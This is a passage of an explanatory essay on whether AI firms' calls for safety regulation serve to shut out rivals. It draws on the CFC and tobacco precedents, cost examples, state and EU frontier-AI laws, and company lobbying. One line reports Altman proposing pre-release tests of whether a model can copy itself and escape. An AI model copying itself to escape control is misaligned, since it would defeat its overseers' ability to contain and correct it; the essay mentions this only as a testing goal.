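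The same law called for a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards, and it listed self-replicating machines first among the subjects to consider. Congress had taken some notice of Drexler's warning but left out his research programme. The law authorized federal agencies to spend about $3.7 billion over four years, largely on the kind of research that Drexler's opponents did, and created no licences or compulsory safety tests. In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve.

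The evidence doesn't show how much the grey goo warning hurt Drexler. Smalley's chemical objections might have kept Drexler out of the programme even if he had never mentioned grey goo. But companies and officials who hoped to sell nanotechnology to the public had an obvious reason to avoid someone associated with warnings that it could end the world. Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy* reports that Drexler later played down the grey goo scenario to direct attention to more serious threats.

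AI companies are in a much stronger position than Drexler was. They have working products and billions in revenue, and officials can't easily leave them out of discussions about AI. Drexler's case suggests that warnings alone don't bring influence, but we can't infer from it what happens when an industry leader warns of disaster.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the leading producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a serious threat. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain how the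 company came to support limits:

1. In the late 1970s American companies and regulators removed CFCs from most spray cans, but European companies went on using them. American producers lost about 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed.
2. Prices stagnated. DuPont had found some possible substitutes, but customers wouldn't pay for them while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so in the early 1980s the company stopped funding the research.
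3. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two of DuPont's own scientists began a review and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested.
4. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits. These would push customers toward substitutes, which the company expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs.

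At five times the price, DuPont could have lost 80% of its sales volume before its revenue fell. The substitutes cost more to make, so profit wouldn't have risen as fast as revenue, but few competitors had the engineering skill to make them.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production before the end of the century. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out in about ten. DuPont supported the protocol partly because it feared a stricter American law.

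DuPont's executives said that the company gave up CFCs because of the science. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence didn't "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*. That month an international panel reported that ozone loss had already begun over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. An executive told Congress that nobody had spent time that week discussing the financial effects.

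Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had seen since 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. Heckert's letter doesn't fit this account well, because a company that simply wanted to create a market for its new products had little reason to argue against deep cuts three weeks before announcing them. DuPont may have wanted the same change on a slower schedule. Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials but no archive of internal documents like the one for tobacco, so the case for a profit motive rests largely on what the company knew and stood to earn.

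Governments held the authority afterwards, and they used it in ways DuPont didn't like. In 1990 they tightened the Montreal Protocol into a complete phase-out of CFCs. The same year Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make from scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, a group of substitutes that damage ozone too, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without DuPont's chemicals, which took away the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

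An AI company that supports regulation is in a different position from DuPont, which could sell a replacement for its dangerous product. No frontier developer has a proven safe substitute for advanced AI ready to sell. DuPont was also giving up a stagnant business, whereas AI companies would be slowing the business their investors are funding. Scientists could also measure chlorine and ozone over Antarctica, which gave negotiators firmer evidence than a forecast.

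### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and four other companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in March 2000. Soon after winning, Philip Morris announced that it wanted some regulation.

Lawsuits had forced the company to release its internal documents. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone found about 3,000 that related to this change. These documents are the best evidence of motive in any of the five cases. Steve Parrish, a senior executive, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. In a company poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of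 Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris also expected a law sooner or later, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder one than a Democratic Congress might. Its lawyers drafted model legislation, and the company hid its support for two bills so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating to Congress. A company lawyer told one representative that it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because then nobody would think the bill was pro-tobacco.

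The rivals had a simpler explanation, and called a later version of the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand (Oneindia, 2007). If a law restricts advertising and makes new products harder to introduce, smaller brands have fewer ways to win customers from the leader. Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market at the time, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. Two months after the law passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to block parts of it. The FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) lists the plaintiffs, and Philip Morris is not among them.

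Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The FDA gained power over the ingredients, marketing and approval of tobacco products. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, set out the limits on that power:

- Products already on the market on February 15, 2007 didn't need the FDA's approval.
- The FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.
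- The law banned strawberry, chocolate and many other flavours, but not menthol.
- Tobacco manufacturers and growers got three seats, without votes, on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

Philip Morris had asked for the second of these limits in 2001. It had also wanted small plain-text warnings, the right to keep calling cigarettes "light", and continued federal protection from state rules on advertising. The 2009 law instead required large graphic warnings, banned the word "light", and gave states more power over advertising. Health groups had also bargained over the bill, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, whose president, Matt Myers, said the cost to a company would depend on how responsible it was, not on its size.

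Glantz and colleagues think even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market. Later market figures support this only weakly. Marlboro still had 40.5% of American cigarette sales in 2025, according to Zacks' *Can Altria's Marlboro Brand Power Sustain Its Market Share?*, but that is one brand's share, and the earlier 51% covered the whole company. Philip Morris also led the market long before 2009, so a stable share wouldn't prove that the law had protected it.

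The law has since caused problems for the company as well. In September 2026 two subsidiaries of Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, sued the FDA over its reviews of new products. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart'* that Altria's chief executive, Sal Mancuso, said reviews that should take six months had sometimes taken six years, while illegal products, particularly from China, won customers. A judge paused the case while the FDA reconsidered its rules. The public is also still waiting for the graphic warnings. An appeals court upheld a delay of them in August 2026, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

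People knew much more about cigarettes than they now know about AI, which comparisons between the two usually overlook. Smoking had already killed millions, so Philip Morris didn't need to predict anything. It also led a shrinking market in which the products barely changed, so a rule protecting existing products was worth much more to it than it would be to an AI company whose best model may be out of date within months.

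### Who warned and who gained

| Case | Who warned | What the warners or the company stood to gain | Main rules | Who held authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Manhattan Project scientists | Freedom from the Army, open research | Atomic Energy Act, 1946: civilian commission, state ownership, strict secrecy | The commission, Congress and the president, with scientists as advisers |
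| Recombinant DNA | Academic biologists | Control of their own research; for a few, patents and a company | NIH guidelines, 1976; no federal law | The NIH and its advisory committee |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler | Funding and recognition for molecular manufacturing | Research act, 2003: money and studies, no licences | Federal research agencies and mainstream scientists |
| Ozone | Academic chemists, then government scientists; DuPont resisted until 1986 | For DuPont, a market for expensive substitutes | Montreal Protocol, 1987, tightened in 1990 | Governments, with advice from industry |
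| Tobacco | Doctors and health officials; Philip Morris resisted until 2000 | For Philip Morris, a better reputation, a milder law and possibly a safer market lead | Tobacco Control Act, 2009: FDA powers, but no ban on cigarettes | The FDA, within limits that Philip Morris had helped to negotiate |

What happened to the experts who warned of disaster depended more on the positions they already held than on how alarming their warnings were. The biologists kept most of the authority over their field because they already sat on the funding agency's committees and Congress failed to create a rival body. The government considered the bomb too important to leave to the atomic scientists. Drexler had neither an institution nor a working machine, and the funding went to people who had both.

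DuPont and Philip Morris gained more from regulation, but neither gave the first warning. Both fought the scientists for years, then supported regulation when they thought it was coming anyway. DuPont gave something like a warning of its own in 1991, when it had substitutes to sell. Its executives took new findings about ozone to the head of the EPA and urged faster action.

None of the five cases includes a company that was the first to warn that its own product might cause a catastrophe. The histories of CFCs and tobacco support the claim that a large company can profit from rules after others have warned of the danger, but they give much less support to the claim that a company gains power by giving the warning itself. AI executives have done both, and their early warnings look more like those of the biologists in 1974, who spoke up before anyone had threatened them with a law. The biologists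 went on to write their own rules and lobby against stricter ones, as critics expect AI companies to do, but they had far less money at stake in 1974.

### When a rule helps both the company and the public

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of a rule that benefited both incumbents and nearly everyone else. The large chemical companies gained a market that small producers, especially in developing countries, couldn't easily enter. The world also stopped making most CFCs, which has helped the ozone layer heal, as INSEAD (2026) notes in a case study on DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

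DuPont's profit alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the protocol served the public interest. A critic could argue that the company's influence delayed the phase-out by a few years. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. Neither objection is a reason to think the world would have been better off without the protocol.

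The tobacco law is a harder case because it may have reduced smoking while protecting the largest seller of cigarettes. It forbids a ban on cigarettes, whereas the protocol led to a ban on the product it covered. A large company supported each rule, so we can't judge from that support which one served the public better.

Lawmakers can also keep a useful rule and take back some of what it gives established companies. Congress did this by taxing CFCs. At the 1990 talks in London, countries set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, but they refused to require companies to license the new technology, so the big producers kept much of their advantage.

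## Do AI safety rules shut out smaller competitors?

A safety rule can help a large AI company even while costing it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called the strategy of gaining an advantage this way "raising rivals' costs." A company that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money straight away and may never get it back. Raising their costs benefits the company sooner, even if they stay in business. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the company can raise its price or take some of their customers. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost.

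In coal mining, for example, large mines relied on machines and small ones on labour, so a high wage across the industry hurt the small mines most. Large operators could therefore profit from agreeing to pay their miners more.

Most of the costs of an AI safety rule are fixed. A company pays about the same for a safety plan or an audit whether its model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Large companies can afford fixed costs more easily. But unlike wages, these costs don't make each extra sale more expensive, so a small company that can pay them has no particular reason to raise its prices. An incumbent therefore gains mainly if the costs drive competitors out or stop new ones from starting.

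### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. If the small company's profit was below 20% of revenue, the rule makes it unprofitable and it may close. If the large company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $20 million in new sales to recover the cost of the rule, so it comes out ahead if it gains more than 40% of the small company's sales.

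If the rule exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing. The large one still pays $10 million and gets nothing in return, because its competitor is still in business. A company just above the threshold pays the largest share of its revenue, 2%.

Delay makes the rule worse for the large company. Suppose its next model would raise its revenue by 10%, but compulsory tests delay its release by four weeks. The company loses about $77 million in sales, or $38 million in profit, nearly four times what it spends on compliance. A competitor too small or too far behind to need the tests can use those weeks to catch up.

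The real cost of delay could be higher. Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), pointed out that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves less time to recover the cost.

An incumbent gains overall from a safety rule when the profit it takes from excluded competitors exceeds its compliance costs plus the profit it loses to delay. In the example with an exemption and a delay, the rule costs the large company $48 million. It would gain only $25 million even if the small company disappeared and all its customers switched to the large one.

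The example leaves out two things that could help the incumbent. First, a delay harms each frontier developer less if its main competitors have to wait too. Second, a start-up with $50 million in sales might become a serious threat in three years, so removing it early could be worth far more to the incumbent than winning its present customers.

### Which companies the laws cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has two thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips to do that much computing would cost very roughly $140 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than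 $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, but the European Union's AI Act doesn't.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties for the largest companies or models | Relief for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | Below $500 million in revenue, a short report on each model and reports of serious incidents |
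| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Similar, plus registration and a share of the state's running costs | Same, and an exemption for academic research |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audits start in 2028 | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes "systemic risk" and requires testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | No revenue exemption; fewer documentation duties for open-source models below the systemic-risk level |

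Amodei has defended SB 53 on X by saying it "completely" exempts companies below the revenue line. This is slightly wrong, because a start-up that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has some duties. For example, it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses. But any company that can afford the training can easily afford these duties.

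Revenue is also an odd measure of a company's size. It classes a laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet as small, and a start-up as large if a large company controls it. New York originally planned to cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The change helps rich newcomers, which are probably the companies an incumbent would most like to keep out.

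California legislators made SB 53 less demanding for companies of every size. They narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee calls the narrowed bill "very light-touch", since it requires companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risk but sets no standard for handling it.

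According to SB 53, the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying with much of the law costs them little. A newcomer has to produce its first framework once its annual revenue passes $500 million, by which point it can afford to.

New York's law is closer to a permit system. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a "pro rata" share of the cost of supervision before they may operate a frontier model in the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final act kept the $500 million revenue threshold, so smaller companies won't share that cost. But if officials divide it equally among the developers above the threshold, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as Google.

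Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. Under its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement takes effect 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, or in January 2028 if that is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings.

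Fixed costs multiply if each state requires something different, and lawyers disagree about how much the California, New York and Illinois laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and effectively a national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The laws' definitions are similar, which supports the first view. Their duties differ more, but a developer can often meet the strictest version everywhere, for example by reporting incidents within New York's 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

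The EU's rules are the most likely of the four to burden a small company. A European start-up that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model has the same basic duties as Google, although the law's preamble asks for simpler ways for small firms to comply. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay that much, but its investors may still worry.

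### What the rules might cost

The best-known cost estimates concern a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

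The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that gets money from technology companies, used the study to calculate that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS replied that the analysis treated every company as if it were starting from nothing, and that most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk.

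Each side had a reason to prefer its own figure, since the Commission was proposing the law and the center's funders would have to obey it. But even the lower estimates are mostly fixed costs, so they support the concern about small companies in the high-risk part of the law, though they provide very little evidence about frontier models. For the American state laws, the revenue threshold limits the burden, as in the worked example.

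### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Most of these AI laws are too new to have affected competition, so the closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The EU began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, and it applies to organizations of almost every size.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement of the GDPR began. A week after it began, websites were using about 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although concentration remained higher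 in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google gained market share while its competitors lost business. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because some of the apps that were never released would probably have become popular.

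These studies are good evidence that a rule with few exemptions can favour the largest companies, at least for a while, but weaker evidence that fixed compliance costs were the reason. Website owners who fear a fine may drop an obscure vendor because they trust Google's lawyers more, however much the small vendor has spent on compliance. Websites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, so the researchers had no clean comparison group. The advertising technology market was also already becoming more concentrated.

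The GDPR resembles the first version of the worked example, in which every company pays, so its effects are better evidence about the EU's rules for general-purpose models than about SB 53. A closer test of the American laws would compare AI companies just below $500 million in revenue with those just above it. If the laws are a serious burden, we would expect some companies approaching that threshold to limit their growth or sell themselves to a larger developer.

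### The objection about small custom models

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a new call for federal AI legislation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, called it obvious regulatory capture. His main argument, quoted in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), was that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan wouldn't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use.

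If a safety rule applies to each model separately, a small company with many models could pay more to comply than a large company with few. Suppose an audit costs $100,000. A large laboratory that sells one family of models to everyone might need only one audit. A smaller company that builds 200 custom models for hospitals and factories would need 200 audits, which would cost $20 million.

The three state laws largely avoid this problem. Training a custom model for a hospital takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and its maker probably earns less than $500 million. The difficult case is a small company that adapts somebody else's very large model. SB 53 probably doesn't make that company a frontier developer, because it defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used". There is some doubt because the law counts the original training as well as later changes when it measures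 a model's computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which are clearer, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original computing power.

Sacks, though, was objecting to a federal proposal with a lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* says he was discussing a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the figure it gives for leading models. Developers rarely publish such figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. By the rough calculation above, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which is too much for most makers of custom models but affordable for a well-funded start-up.

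Sacks had made a similar point in October about a bill that Anthropic had drafted. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

This objection is stronger than the one about custom models because of the word "eventually". As Ball argued in 2025, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, including small ones that may be unable to comply. It can also miss models it should cover, as with some early reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier but fell below thresholds lawmakers had written before developers knew how to build such models. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models. A revenue exemption partly does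 this, and adding one to whatever threshold Congress chose would answer most of Sacks's complaint. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because they can build dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, particularly ones that people can download and alter. Ball estimated that any capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon, an exempt company might therefore be able to train a similar model a year or two later. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

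Lawmakers could deal with this by basing duties on what a model can do. Every developer would run a cheap test for the most dangerous abilities, and only those whose models showed those abilities would need expensive safeguards. The government could also pay for small companies' tests. Either approach would reduce large companies' advantage but not remove it, because a small company with a dangerous model would still have to pay for the safeguards.

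### Licences and open models

Safety rules most plausibly shut out smaller competitors when a company needs permission to operate, such as a licence, or when a rule requires something that one kind of competitor can't do. In 2023 The Conversation reported that Sam Altman had suggested the US government license companies to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller developer Stability AI, replied that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects a business from competitors.

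A start-up can survive a high fee more easily than a long wait. Suppose it has $60 million and spends $5 million a month. If it waits six months for a licence, it spends half its money before it can sell anything, while an established company keeps earning from its existing models. Officials may also find it easier to approve a company they know.

Sacks calls a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to the fear that regulation would cripple AI, but an industry can thrive even while its regulator keeps newcomers out. American air travel, for example, grew enormously during the 40 years in which the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carrier.

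If only the most capable models needed a licence, the leading companies would be the ones waiting for approval. A challenger would be delayed only once it had nearly caught up. The delay would still matter a great deal to a company trying to overtake the leaders, but not to most start-ups.

The effect of a licence also doesn't show why a company wants one. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026) reports that Sacks said in March that Anthropic might have been acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors. He still called its position regulatory capture, because the rules would create barriers for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require proof of intent.

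Limits on open-weight models could exclude competitors even if they imposed no fees or waiting times. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and change the model. Ball notes that such a developer often can't monitor how people use the model or guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place. A law that required every developer to do both would effectively ban open-weight models, however much money their developers had.

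Rules against publishing model weights would hurt the large companies that publish them as well as start-ups. Many small companies build their products on free models, and without them would have to pay a closed developer for each use. This fee fits Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs better than an audit does, because it would raise the cost of every sale.

The state laws don't go that far. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but they can still release weights openly. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change. If it does, the reason to restrict these models will be that nobody can recall a dangerous one once people have downloaded it, though being able to download them is also what makes them useful to small companies. A limit that applied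 only to models that tested above a set level of danger would leave start-ups the less capable open models, but it would still protect closed developers from competition with free models at the frontier.

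## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing requirement for AI. Licensing is the kind of safety rule most likely to keep newcomers out, and critics often cite his request as proof that AI companies want regulation that shuts out their rivals. The companies have since had to take positions on several bills, and those positions are better evidence of what they want because a bill can become law.

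### Altman's licence

Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses at the hearing which reforms they would make if they ruled for a day. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that Altman would:

1. create an agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain level of capability and can take the licence away
2. write safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape
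3. require audits by independent experts

He said computing power would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he preferred to test what a model could do, such as whether it could help someone create a new biological agent. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working at a smaller scale would get lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for artificial general intelligence, a much more powerful future technology, not for what models could do at the time. So OpenAI might not have needed a licence for GPT-4, then its best model.

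Altman (2023) asked for less in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, and a company that only has to register can't be refused permission.

Some of what Altman said at the hearing supports the critics. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the danger of a few companies controlling AI, Altman said there were also benefits, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to run the new agency, and Altman said he loved his current job but offered to send names of people who could run it.

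One of the industry's critics also wanted something like licences, so the idea can't have appealed only to incumbents. Gary Marcus, a researcher who had often attacked OpenAI's claims, asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs, and for an agency that could recall products. The company witness who disagreed, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules on particular uses of AI.

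At least four senators from both parties supported a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress never created it.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

Eight months before the hearing, OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. Perrigo (2023) revealed the request in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents that officials had released. The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some drafts would have classed general-purpose models as high-risk. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it for risky purposes (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply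 AI to a high-risk use.

This would have moved costs from the developers of large models to their customers, many of them smaller companies. It wouldn't have excluded rival developers, because they would have avoided the same duties too.

The draft that European legislators approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, it put "foundation models" in a separate category, which OpenAI had encouraged, and gave their makers a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported.

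That is true of the draft, but less so of the final Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, whatever customers use them for. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but is still regulated. Its paper also can't show how much of the change OpenAI caused, since two much larger companies wanted the same thing.

The paper also doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in the Senate. OpenAI sent it before releasing ChatGPT or GPT-4, and someone could reasonably think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless but that a far more capable successor would need a licence. It is harder to explain in this way why Altman told reporters in London, about a week after the hearing, that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

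The companies' positions diverged further in 2025, when the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### California's SB 1047

California could have acted on the warnings in 2024 by enacting SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

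OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government because it concerned national security. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize any of the bill's provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta particularly objected to potential liability for models it had released openly and others had altered.

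Musk supported the bill, although xAI was training models large enough to fall under it. He wrote on X that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

Anthropic took a position in between. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators made changes, including limits on the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic wasn't certain.

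Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, described in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He wrote that he had believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that the others hated it far more than they usually hate legislation. So he drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned Newsom.

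Readers of the post asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws. The company did directly influence the bill's text, and the changes weakened enforcement. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would still have to show that the original bill served the public better, which isn't obvious if it had no chance of becoming law. The weaker version didn't become law either, because Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

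Every company in this dispute expected the bill to cover its own models, so differences in coverage can't explain why they disagreed. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that the richest companies would be the keenest on the bill, since they could most easily afford to comply. But Google and Meta opposed it, and the two companies that came closest to supporting it, Anthropic and xAI, were smaller challengers. Musk may have had a commercial motive, but as a challenger rather than an incumbent. He was in a bitter legal dispute with OpenAI, which was ahead of xAI, and may have been happy to see it slowed down.

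### Requests to the Trump administration

President Trump, who wanted less regulation, returned to office in January 2025, and OpenAI published an "economic blueprint" that month. According to *Star-Spangled AI*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the blueprint was a pivot for the company, which two years earlier had stressed the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight but now rejected that need in the language of the political right. The group campaigns for AI regulation, so it had reason to be disappointed.

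In March, companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. They asked for quite different things:

- OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, which would also give the companies relief from state laws. OpenAI also urged the government to use AI tools "at the pace of the private sector".
- Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models.
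- Anthropic predicted that extremely powerful AI might arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to test models for dangers to national security, restrict exports of advanced chips more tightly, and help the industry get far more electricity. It didn't ask for preemption.

OpenAI's submission weakens the defence that it had opposed SB 1047 only because regulation belonged in Washington, since the company asked for a voluntary arrangement once it had the federal government's attention. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May, he warned against ill-considered regulation that would leave American AI "slowed down". He also said that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be disastrous, although two years earlier he had proposed a licence that worked in much the same way.

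### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to keep the ban.

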